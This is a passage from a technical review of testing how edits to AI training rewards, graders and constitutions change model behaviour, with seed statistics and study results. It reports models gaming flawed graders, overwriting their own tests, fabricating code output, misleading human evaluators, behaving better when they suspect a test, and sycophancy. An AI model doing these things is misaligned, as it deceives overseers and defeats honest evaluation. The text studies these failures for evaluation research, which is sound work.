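3. Apply Fisher's exact test to the four counts. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both agents had the same true success rate. The pair counts as different if p is below 0.05.
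4. Discard every pair in which the original agent failed more often than the mutant.
5. Count the mutant as detected if at least half of the remaining pairs differ.

For example, if step 4 removes two pairs and four of the other eight differ, the tests have detected the mutant.

µPRL also discards mutants that would say little about the tests. It replays each pair on the original agent's training situations. If even these don't detect the mutant, µPRL treats it as probably equivalent. If the mutant fails, on average, in more than 90% of the training situations that the original handled, µPRL treats it as trivial.

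Thomas and colleagues ran this on four tasks with four common training algorithms. The last two columns give the average share of valid pairs in which the tests found a difference:

| Task and algorithm | Mutants detectable on training situations | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, DQN | 72% | 66% | 71% |
| Balancing a pole, PPO | 10% | 45% | 55% |
| Moon landing, PPO | 85% | 8% | 73% |
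| Moon landing, DQN | 84% | 31% | 77% |
| Parking a car, SAC | 90% | 20% | 95% |
| Parking a car, TQC | 65% | 3% | 53% |
| Humanoid robot, SAC | 81% | 0% | 17% |
| Humanoid robot, TQC | 30% | 5% | 10% |

On the humanoid robot, even the strong tests missed most differences. Results for a single operator also varied by task. With PPO, only one of five changes to the discount factor was detectable in the pole-balancing task, compared with all five in the moon-landing task. The discount factor was the only part of the reward that µPRL edited, so these results are mostly about other training settings.

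Step 4 makes sense when the edit is a fault expected to make the agent worse. But a specification edit can move behavior in either direction, so a developer should keep every pair.

### The verdict depends on the rule

Tambon and colleagues, who built the earlier tool RLMutation, trained 20 agents per version and applied three detection rules to them:

- **Ratio:** the mutant earns less than 90% of the original's average reward in at least 80% of pairs.
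- **Reward test:** the two groups' rewards differ with p below 0.05 and by at least half a standard deviation.
- **Distance test:** the rewards of original and mutant agents are further apart than those of two samples of original agents, by the same statistical standard.

For pole balancing with the algorithm A2C, the ratio rule detected seven of twelve mutants, the reward test ten and the distance test all twelve. For the moon landing with DQN, however, the ratio rule detected more mutants than the reward test, eight of ten compared with seven. A developer who chose the rule after seeing the results could often get the verdict they preferred.

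A rule that detects more mutants may also raise more false alarms, so it needs a trial on unedited copies. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, did this for a rule much like the reward test. They trained 200 networks to recognize handwritten digits, and 200 more for each of five mutants that lacked part of the training data. They then repeatedly drew 20 networks from each group and applied the rule:

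| Training data deleted | Chance that the rule detects a "mutant" |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3% | 13% |
| 9% | 45% |
| 12% | 47% |
| 19% | 85% |
| 31% | 100% |

The 6% in the first row is about what a threshold of 0.05 should produce. The middle rows are more troubling because two teams that each trained 20 copies of the 9% mutant would reach opposite verdicts about half the time. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a probability of detection instead of a yes or no. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) applies the same idea to single test inputs by estimating how often each input exposes a mutant across retrainings.

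### Fixing the tests in advance

With language models, the developer also has to choose which behaviors to measure, and should do so before training. This choice strongly affected the results in research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model misbehave much more widely. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the first study of the effect reported a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions its researchers had picked afterwards for their interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered beforehand.

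The tests should include behaviors that the edit shouldn't affect. For the earlier edit that deleted "serious" from a rule about harm, these include refusals of plainly dangerous requests, answers to ordinary chemistry questions, honesty and coding ability. Some of these behaviors should be far from the edit's subject, since side effects can spread, as OpenAI's goblins did.

The developer should also decide how large a change has to be to matter. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested each fine-tuned model on 200 multiple-choice questions per type of misbehavior, with 20 samples per question. With that much data, a shift of about half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so they counted a change only if it was both significant and larger than the drift caused by harmless fine-tuning. For a specification edit, the matching baseline is the variation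 between training runs on the original specification.

The same model can also answer a prompt differently each time it is sampled. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging a prompt by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and recommends at least ten samples for deployment decisions. Repeated sampling matters most when the developer wants to know which prompts the retrained model handles differently. For estimating an average rate, new prompts usually add more information than repeated samples of old ones.

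### Harmful answers: 2% or 5%?

Suppose a model trained on the original specification gives harmful answers to 10 of 500 prompts (2%), and a model trained on an edited version gives them to 25 of 500 (5%). Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.015, which is evidence that the two models differ. But it can't show whether the edit caused the difference, because it doesn't measure how much the rate varies between training seeds.

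The developer therefore trains two more models on each version:

| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 2% | 0% | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| **Mutant** | 5% | 3% | 7% | 5% | 2 points |

The averages are still 2% and 5%, but one original model now has a higher rate than one of the mutants. A t-test, which treats each trained model as one observation, divides the difference by its standard error:

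t = 3 / (2 × √(1/3 + 1/3)) ≈ 1.8

With six models, t would have to exceed 2.78 to be significant at the 0.05 level. Here p is about 0.14, and the 95% confidence interval for the edit's effect runs from −1.5 to 7.5 points. The result is inconclusive because the edit may well have raised the rate by 3 points but may also have had no effect.

Pooling the answers would hide variation between training runs. Fisher's exact test on 30 harmful answers out of 1,500 versus 75 out of 1,500 gives a p-value of around 0.00001, but it treats the 3,000 answers as independent evidence about the edit when they come from only six training runs.

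µPRL's rule has a related weakness because it applies Fisher's test within each pair. If harmful-answer rates vary by 2 points between seeds, two models trained on the same specification would differ significantly roughly a third of the time. Even with ten pairs, µPRL's rule would then detect a "mutant" with no edit at all roughly a third of the time, partly because step 4 leaves only about half the pairs.

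The 2-point standard deviation is invented but plausible. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for harmful answers and 8 points for refusals of harmless requests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of unsafe requests, depending on the seed.

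### How many seeds

*What Broke & Why* (2026) works out how many seeds a comparison needs. To detect a true difference Δ when the standard deviation between seeds is σ, each version needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

runs. The two constants correspond to a significance level of 0.05 and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a standard deviation of 5 points, differences of 5, 3 and 2 points need 16, 44 and about 99 runs per version. In the harmful-answer example, the formula gives seven, or about eight after a correction for the small sample.

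Once each model has been tested on a few hundred prompts, adding more helps only a little. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that training variation was about twice the sampling variation that researchers usually quote. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studied game-playing agents and found that testing each one three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed only from 43 to 36.

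*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared two training methods with three seeds each. The methods averaged 84.5% and 87.7% accuracy, with standard deviations of about 0.3 points, so three seeds were plenty to detect the difference. This comparison needed few seeds because accuracy averaged over 14 benchmarks is much more stable than the rate of a rare harmful answer.

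That experiment also shows that pairing runs by seed may not help. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, compared with about 0.47 expected for unrelated runs with the same spreads. With three pairs this could be chance, but pairing is unlikely to help much anyway, because once two runs receive different rewards, their models write different answers and learn from different data.

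An edit usually affects only the later stages of training, so all runs can start from one pretrained model. This saves most of the compute and removes some of the variation between runs. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model from a shared starting point had standard deviations of only 0.6 to 1.0 points in success rate.

But the result then applies to that starting model, and another one may respond differently. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to models from 75 pretraining runs, covering 25 data recipes with three seeds each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). The data recipe explained 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining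 run 32%, and the seed of the safety training 19%. Repeating only the safety training would miss the variation from the first two. When the researchers ranked two data recipes using one model from each, the order was the reverse of the one given by the full averages 23.4% of the time.

A mean and standard deviation can also hide a run that went badly wrong. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained summarization models at three sizes with four seeds each. Two of the four smallest models earned more reward than the others by running words together without spaces. A judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time. A developer would need many runs to notice an edit that raised the chance of such a collapse from one in ten to three in ten, so every run is worth reporting separately.

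### Claiming that an edit had no effect

A nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that a paraphrase was harmless. Suppose three models trained on a paraphrase average 2.2% harmful answers, compared with 2% for the originals, again with a standard deviation of 2 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to 3.7 points. This includes the 3-point rise from the worked example, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size.

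An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an edit is harmless. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest change they would consider harmless, and claims "no effect" only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. If the true effect is zero and the standard deviation is 2 points, the developer needs about 18 runs per version for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 70 with a margin of 1 point. Showing that an edit is harmless can therefore take more runs than showing that it matters. Few developers will do 70 runs per version, so most should report the interval and leave the question open.

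### Many edits and many behaviors

A developer who tests 12 edits on ten behaviors each makes 120 comparisons. At a threshold of 0.05, about six would be significant even if no edit had any effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004. Detecting the 3-point rise would then take about 20 runs per version instead of eight.

The developer needs fewer training runs if they name one main behavior for each edit before training. This leaves 12 main comparisons, for which about 15 runs per version are enough. The other 108 comparisons can still suggest side effects, which the developer then checks on models trained with new seeds. New seeds matter because results can depend on the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment with two seeds each, three showed a significant effect on only one seed.

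All 12 comparisons also use the same models trained on the original specification. If those models happen to give unusually few harmful answers, every edit will look harmful. A standard remedy is to train more models on the original than on each edited version, by a factor of about the square root of the number of edits. For 12 edits, that means three or four times as many.

### Models that suspect a test

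Some models behave better when they think someone is testing them, so an edit that makes a model suspect tests more often can appear to make it safer. Suppose that, on a given set of prompts, every model gives harmful answers 6% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If models trained on the original specification suspect a test on one prompt in six, their measured rate of harmful answers is 5%. If models trained on the edited specification suspect a test on four prompts in six, their measured rate is 2%. The edit appears to have removed more than half of the harmful answers, but the models would behave the same in ordinary use.

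More seeds would only make this misleading result more precise. The developer can instead measure suspicion in both versions, for example by counting how often the model's reasoning mentions a test, although this misses any suspicion that isn't written down. They can also write each prompt in two forms, one resembling an exam and one based on a real conversation, and check whether the edit has a similar effect on both. Dropping the answers where the model expressed suspicion is risky because the remaining prompts may be easier or harder for one version than for the other.

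The comparison needs extra care when the edited clause is about evaluations, such as a rule against gaming them, because a change in the model's suspicion that it is being tested may be part of the intended effect.

### Cheaper substitutes for full training

Eight full training runs per version are out of reach for a large commercial model. Developers can use cheaper experiments to decide which edits deserve more expensive ones:

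| Method | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Put the edited specification in the prompt | Sampling answers | Anything the model learns from reward, including exploits |
| Sample many answers, keep those the edited specification scores highest, and fine-tune on them | Sampling, grading and a short training run | Answers that the starting model almost never gives |
| Run the whole process on a small model | Many small training runs | Behavior that appears only in larger models |
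| Train the full-size model | One or more full training runs | Small effects, since there will be few seeds |

Prompting is a better substitute for retraining when the edit is to a constitution than when it is to reward code. A model can read a rule and follow it, but showing it rewards is a poor imitation of training on them. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six models records of earlier attempts along with the reward for each. The models improved, but they improved almost as much when the researchers flipped, randomized or removed the rewards. A sign error in the reward would therefore look nearly harmless in such an experiment.

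The effect of a prompt edit can also depend on the model. In *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) automatically added, removed or replaced single concepts in prompts. Irrelevant variables in math problems confused GPT-5 but had little effect on three other models. A prompt experiment should at least use the model the developer plans to train.

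Selecting answers and fine-tuning on them changes the weights, so it can reveal side effects on other prompts. However, it gives the model few examples of rare behavior to learn from. If an exploit appears in one in 10,000 answers and the developer keeps the best of every 16, only about 0.16% of the selected answers will contain it, or one or two in a training set of 1,000. Under reinforcement learning, the model could find the same exploit and be rewarded for it thousands of times. Repeating the cycle of sampling and fine-tuning narrows this gap but takes more compute.

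Researchers have begun to predict the outcome of fine-tuning from the data alone. Chen and colleagues built a forecaster in which a language model rates the training data and a simple statistical model turns the ratings into a probability. Given one case where a type of misbehavior increased and one where it didn't, the forecaster ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It did better than language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data. This is some evidence against using weak models to predict strong ones, though it may partly reflect how poorly language models forecast in general. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to filter training data, misbehavior usually fell on multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear. The multiple-choice tests may therefore have measured something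 different from the behavior that matters.

The evidence on whether small models can substitute for large ones is mixed. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three versions of a reward that differed in which tests counted. With three seeds per version, the reward shifted the kinds of failure in the same way at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, so a small substitute would have missed it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship with size across eight models and 13 data sets, but it used only one seed for each combination and measured misalignment differently from Schreiber and Goldstein.

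A small model may better predict a large model's behavior when the measurement suits small models. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) found that small models predicted large models' reasoning scores well if the test resembled pretraining and matched the target task. The test resembled pretraining because it measured the probability the model gave to a good written solution. A developer could similarly measure how an edit changes the probability of a harmful answer, even if the small model rarely produces one. This may not work for safety behavior, even though it worked for reasoning.

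The developer can check a substitute for full retraining by testing a few edits with both methods, including a paraphrase and an obvious fault. If the substitute ranks these edits wrongly, it is no use for choosing among the rest. If it ranks them correctly, that supports using it for similar edits, though five or six examples can't establish much more.

At full scale, the developer may be able to afford only one run per version. If repeated runs elsewhere suggest a standard deviation of 2 points, the scores of the two runs must differ by more than 1.96 × 2 × √2, or about 5.5 points, to be significantly different. Estimates of this variation from small models can be too high. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, the standard deviation of coding scores was about 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and at most about 0.5 at 32 billion. Estimates from repeating only the last stage of training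 at full size can be too low, because all the runs share the same earlier training.

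## Retraining on edited reward code and rubrics

Retraining experiments rarely use as many seeds as the previous section recommends. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers* and note that several central results rest on a single seed or a single pairing of model and grader. Some effects are so large that this hardly matters. In the most extreme case, adding one condition to a grader cut a model's arithmetic accuracy from 86% to under 1%. Other edits of about the same size had almost no effect.

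### Replacing what the reward measures

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, edited the rewards of small agents in four simulations. The agents controlled traffic, set rules during an epidemic, gave insulin to a patient and played an Atari game. They wrote nine altered rewards, each a plausible attempt at the original goal, trained agents on them and scored the agents with the original reward.

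| Edit | Example | Original reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weight of a term | Penalize lane changes too little | 1 of 4 |
| Replace one measure with another | Use average speed instead of commute time | 3 of 4 |
| Measure only part of the system | Track speed only near a merge | 1 of 1 |

Nine edits are too few to establish that reweighting is safer. Three of the weight changes look harmless in the table, but the one in the Atari game lowered the original reward once the agent trained for longer.

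In four of the five harmful cases, the damage appeared abruptly as the researchers made the network larger. In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the edit rewarded high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because the many cars already on the highway then never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because the people in the stopped car never arrived.

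A developer who compared the two rewards on sample behavior would have missed most of these faults. Pan and colleagues found that the original and altered rewards were positively correlated in all but one of the environments they checked, even on the trained agent's behavior. The exception was the swap of speed for commute time.

### Passing any answer that contains a certain word

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, made similar edits for language models. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can grade perfectly, and then introduced one fault at a time into the grader. All the edits change the grader's meaning, and most would take about a line of code. Both models started out getting around 20% of answers correct.

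| Edit to the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Pass half of the wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fail half of the correct answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fail correct answers that use a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Pass answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Pass any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
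| Pass any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The last two edits differ by one word. With "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then mostly reasoned correctly, but they stopped improving early because every answer already earned full marks. With "python", they wrote code they could not run and made up its output. The reward had reinforced a whole way of answering along with the word. Egashira and colleagues repeated the main experiments with three seeds and saw the same pattern each time, as well as in a 32-billion-parameter model.

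To find out what makes a phrase dangerous, they trained 51 more models, each with a different three-word phrase that guaranteed a pass. Two properties of the phrase before training explained most of the outcome. One was how often the model already used it. The other was how good the answers containing it were, measured in standard deviations above or below the average answer to the same question. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

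| Phrase | Share of answers before training | Quality of those answers | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Answers containing "reason step by" and "let me verify" were equally poor, but only the reward for "reason step by", the more common phrase, was harmful. The model trained with that reward ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Correct answers also earned a reward and seldom contained "let me verify", so training made that phrase rarer before the model could learn to exploit it.

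A developer can measure both properties by sampling answers from the starting model, if someone can grade the sample correctly and knows which phrases to look for. The grader's initial error rate is much less useful. Egashira and colleagues tested graders that passed near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. These graders made fewer errors at the start than one that passed near misses on both sides, but the models trained with them were worse, possibly because a one-sided error pushes every estimate in the same direction.

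The effect of the "python" edit also depended on how consistently the grader applied it. When the word guaranteed a pass, training collapsed. When the word got an undeserved pass 80% of the time, one model started to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited it. This is likely because careful arithmetic can never score higher than a word that always passes, but it can easily score higher than one that passes half the time.

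A mutant can also be harmless for one starting model and ruinous for another. The "python" edit had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model because that model never wrote the word during training. The fault stayed dormant, like a faulty line of code in the seven tests that never run it. An edit that accepted near misses only slowed the other two models down, but it made the Qwen model collapse at almost every tolerance. The Qwen model could already get close to the right answer, so the edited reward did little to push it toward exact answers.

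Graders in ordinary use have faults of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that tended to pass anything that began like reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". With another grader, five of ten training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. If half of all runs collapse, a developer who trains three models has a one-in-eight chance of seeing no collapse.

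Other consistent errors do little harm because the model has no practical way to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi report that weak test suites for programming problems raised the training reward by 8.4 points over 800 steps, while accuracy on separate problems barely changed.

These experiments show no clear counterpart to the abrupt changes that Pan and colleagues saw with network size. The starting model's tendencies mattered more than its size. Behavior can still change suddenly during training. When a model can overwrite its own tests, as in the five-line reward, its early attempts to cheat may fail and become rarer before one succeeds. One small model, Phi-4-mini, ended up cheating in 99.9% of attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems.

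### Flipping verdicts at random

A grader that errs at random can still favor correct answers. Suppose it passes a share a of wrong answers and fails a share b of correct ones, and its errors depend on nothing else. A correct answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong answer earns a, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − a − b

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so only the gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers affects which ones it favors. A grader that flips 30% of all verdicts shrinks this gap from 1 to 0.4. At 50%, the gap is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Above 50%, training favors wrong answers.

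Random grading errors mostly cancel out. Suppose a grader gives 1,000 undeserved points across 100,000 answers, half of which contain a bulleted list. If the points fall at random, answers with and without lists get about 500 each, and the difference is typically around 30. If the grader consistently favors lists, all 1,000 points go to answers with lists. With a hundred times as many answers, the random difference grows only tenfold, to around 300, while the consistent one grows to 100,000. The model can also respond to a consistent error by writing more lists, which makes the error more frequent.

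Experiments partly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi cite, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems, still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% without the flips. With 50% flipped, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

But the same researchers found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, where the formula predicts slower learning. The kind of flip also matters. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every verdict on up to 15% of questions lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of verdicts on individual answers lowered them by 3 to 5. For the same J, passing wrong answers does more damage than failing correct ones. At J = 0.3, *Rate or Fate?* reports a final score of 14.6 when the grader's errors were mostly passing wrong answers and 16.0 when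 they were mostly failing correct ones, compared with 20.8 for an accurate grader.

A KL penalty can turn slower learning into a permanent loss, because the penalty has more influence relative to the reward when the reward gap is smaller. With β = 0.2 and no normalization, a model that starts at 20% correct would reach 97% under an accurate grader but only 65% under the noisy one, however long it trained. El Mansouri and colleagues, who used a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, found that random flips caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Part of the loss came from their setup, since restoring a standard limit on the size of each update recovered about 6 points.

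The cancellation argument fails entirely when errors depend on the answer. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model tended to give. Accuracy fell steadily as they replaced more reference answers, by 1.5 points at 10% and 9.8 points at 100%. A correction designed for random noise didn't help, even when they gave it the true error rates.

### Models that improve under random rewards

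*Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards have J = 0, so according to the formula the model should have learned nothing. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained with random rewards, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent math contest.

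Contamination probably explains part of this. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training on random rewards activates shortcuts that let the model retrieve stored answers instead of working them out.

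Common training algorithms clip their updates, which limits how far one step can change an answer's probability. *Spurious Rewards* originally proposed that clipping amplifies habits the model already has, and Qwen's habit of reasoning in code works well on math. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this, arguing that the bias from clipping is too small to teach anything and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. It also notes that Qwen's math models are very sensitive to prompt format, so a badly chosen prompt can lower the starting score. Some of the later gain may then come from the model relearning how to present its answers.

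*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found effects in OLMo 2 as well. Two versions of the model responded differently to the same answers and random rewards. Training on strings of random tokens led to sharply different outcomes depending on whether a math instruction came with them. Even a prompt with no real question can apparently bring out useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

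Whichever explanation is right, an improvement after training doesn't prove that the specification caused it. A mutation experiment should include a version with coin-flip rewards as a control. If that version improves as much as the original, the test is better evidence about the starting model than about the reward. The developer should also repeat the comparison on a second family of models, which few researchers do. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

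### Letting the grader read the story

Fixing a fault is a mutation experiment in reverse, because the edit starts from the faulty version and restores the intended meaning. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, reported an example in which ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators without making them more accurate. In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice.

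Other researchers who tried to build on this work found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the story. The model being trained received only the beginning of the story, and GPT-4o judged that 86% to 89% of these excerpts lacked the information needed to choose the right answer.

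The researchers first reproduced the original result with one of the paper's reward models, then retrained with the full story. This required a newer model that could read longer texts. They also changed the prompts, partly so that the model would reason before answering. To separate these changes from the effect of the story, they ran a third version that kept the new model and prompts but cut the story again:

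| Version | Story | Model and prompts | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cut or missing | Old | About 50%, slightly lower than before |
| Partial repair | Cut or missing | New | Little better than chance |
| Full repair | Complete | New | About 70% |

With two possible answers, chance is 50%. The bottom two rows suggest that access to the story raised accuracy by about 20 points. The top two suggest that the new model or prompts were enough to stop accuracy from falling during training, even without the story, but the researchers didn't test those two changes separately. They also repaired only one of the paper's settings and didn't repeat its study with human evaluators.

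The original team replied that it had withheld the story deliberately, to imitate real evaluators, who often lack the time to check a long text. The team added that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that it had never prompted the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such. Critics objected that the paper didn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier experiments it followed had other help, such as automatic quotation checks.

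This is evidence about sensitivity, because the learned behavior depended heavily on which text the grader and the model received. It doesn't settle how often ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The earlier list of operators included leaking an input to the grader, and it should also include withholding an input the grader needs.

Repairs to graders that mostly reject correct answers have brought much smaller gains. Gupta and Joshi describe a system in which a small model rechecks every answer that a rule-based grader rejects. The system added less than 3 points. Another replacement grader was far more accurate on a fixed test but added only 0.8 points when used as a reward.

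### Reweighting a constitution

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, edited a much larger specification. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Claude's constitution into 329 rubric items, covering behaviors such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Many items rarely applied to their test prompts, so they used 89. They then followed the same procedure for three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B:

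1. Prepare several contrasting answers to each prompt and have the model score them on the 89 items.
2. Have the same model rank the answers according to the full constitution, and fit the item weights that best reproduce its rankings.
3. Change a few of the weights and select the answer to each prompt that now scores highest.
4. Fine-tune the model on the selected answers.

All the edits were meant to change behavior. Each involved only two or four weights, but the changes were large, with sizes set in standard deviations of the original reward:

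| Weights changed | Largest finite change | Effect on the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing the conservative side and arguing the liberal side | 1.5 standard deviations each, in opposite directions | Political lean moved in the intended direction |
| Four kinds of helpfulness | 1 standard deviation each | Answers became more helpful and more harmful |
| Sycophancy and disagreeing for show | 2 standard deviations each, as a penalty | Ratings depended less on the user's opinion |

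Gaebler and colleagues measured political lean on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). Gemma's and Qwen's scores covered at least the full range of the existing models the researchers tested for comparison, counting settings where the political weights overrode everything else. The shift in lean also appeared on seven groups of political topics left out of training, including abortion and guns.

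Other behaviors mostly stayed the same. Changing the political weights had little effect on harmfulness, but raising the helpfulness weights made some models more liberal, particularly the versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed hardest toward conservative answers. Scores on general knowledge and instruction following didn't change much with the weights, although some fine-tuned models scored below the models they started from. These checks cover only a few of the behaviors in the constitution, so the researchers could have missed a side effect like OpenAI's goblins.

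The sycophancy edit corrected a fault in the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings, which rewarded sycophancy even though Claude's constitution discourages it. Here the fault was visible as one positive weight that should have been negative, but it would have been hard to spot in a black-box reward model. To measure the effect of a penalty, the researchers asked each trained model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user said they liked it and once after the user said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models, to below the gaps of the comparison models, but didn't remove it.

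In a further experiment, the researchers changed some of the preference rankings used to fit the reward so that the altered rankings consistently favored gender stereotypes in job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and also applied it to movie recommendations, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could penalize answers that treated men and women differently, but none of its items recorded which gender an answer favored. The comparison isn't quite even, because the ordinary reward models saw twice as many of the altered rankings, and the rubric's weights also had to fit unaltered rankings from the other experiments.

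Gaebler and colleagues trained one model per setting, so their confidence intervals leave out variation between seeds. Still, the effects are hard to attribute to chance because they go in the same direction across several weights and three models. The larger limitation is that the models learned from a small set of prepared answers, about four for each harmful request and nine for each political question. For a harmful request, even an infinite weight on helpfulness could only select the most helpful of the four or so answers. Under reinforcement learning, a model would keep producing new answers and could find ones that score well without being helpful.

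### Rubrics under reinforcement learning

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept their rubrics fixed and changed the grader. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of three stronger models on 83% of medical verdicts, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92%.

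Training widened this difference. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as satisfied by the grader were rejected by all three stronger models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, and stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker grader in much the same way.

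Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. Splitting such criteria is an easy edit to test before training, and it should preserve the rubric's meaning if the weights are split too.

Training with a stronger grader didn't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the model trained with the stronger grader, but judges who didn't use it preferred the original model on 78% of prompts. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the criteria in this data had positive weights, so the model could earn points by adding a claim, and it wasn't directly penalized if the claim was false or irrelevant.

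Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the operator "reward a correlate". They added 0.5 to a rubric score whenever the answer had an irrelevant feature, such as a particular word or self-praise. The bonus was large, since they counted any answer with an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success. They trained Qwen3-4B once with each of four features on each of two data sets. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. With the same kind of word bonus, it started after 116 steps on one data set and 460 on the other.

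The model found a feature sooner if good answers already tended to have it, which fits Egashira and colleagues' results for phrases. Wang and colleagues suspect that, in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time. A short trial run could therefore fail to reveal that a mutant is harmful.

Training with the bonus for self-praise also made the model worse at the task, lowering its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while ordinary rubric training raised it to 47.4. Gaebler and colleagues' method could have produced this result only if some of the prepared answers had contained self-praise. Their evidence that reweighting has predictable effects therefore applies to choosing among ordinary answers, and it may not carry over to long reinforcement learning runs.

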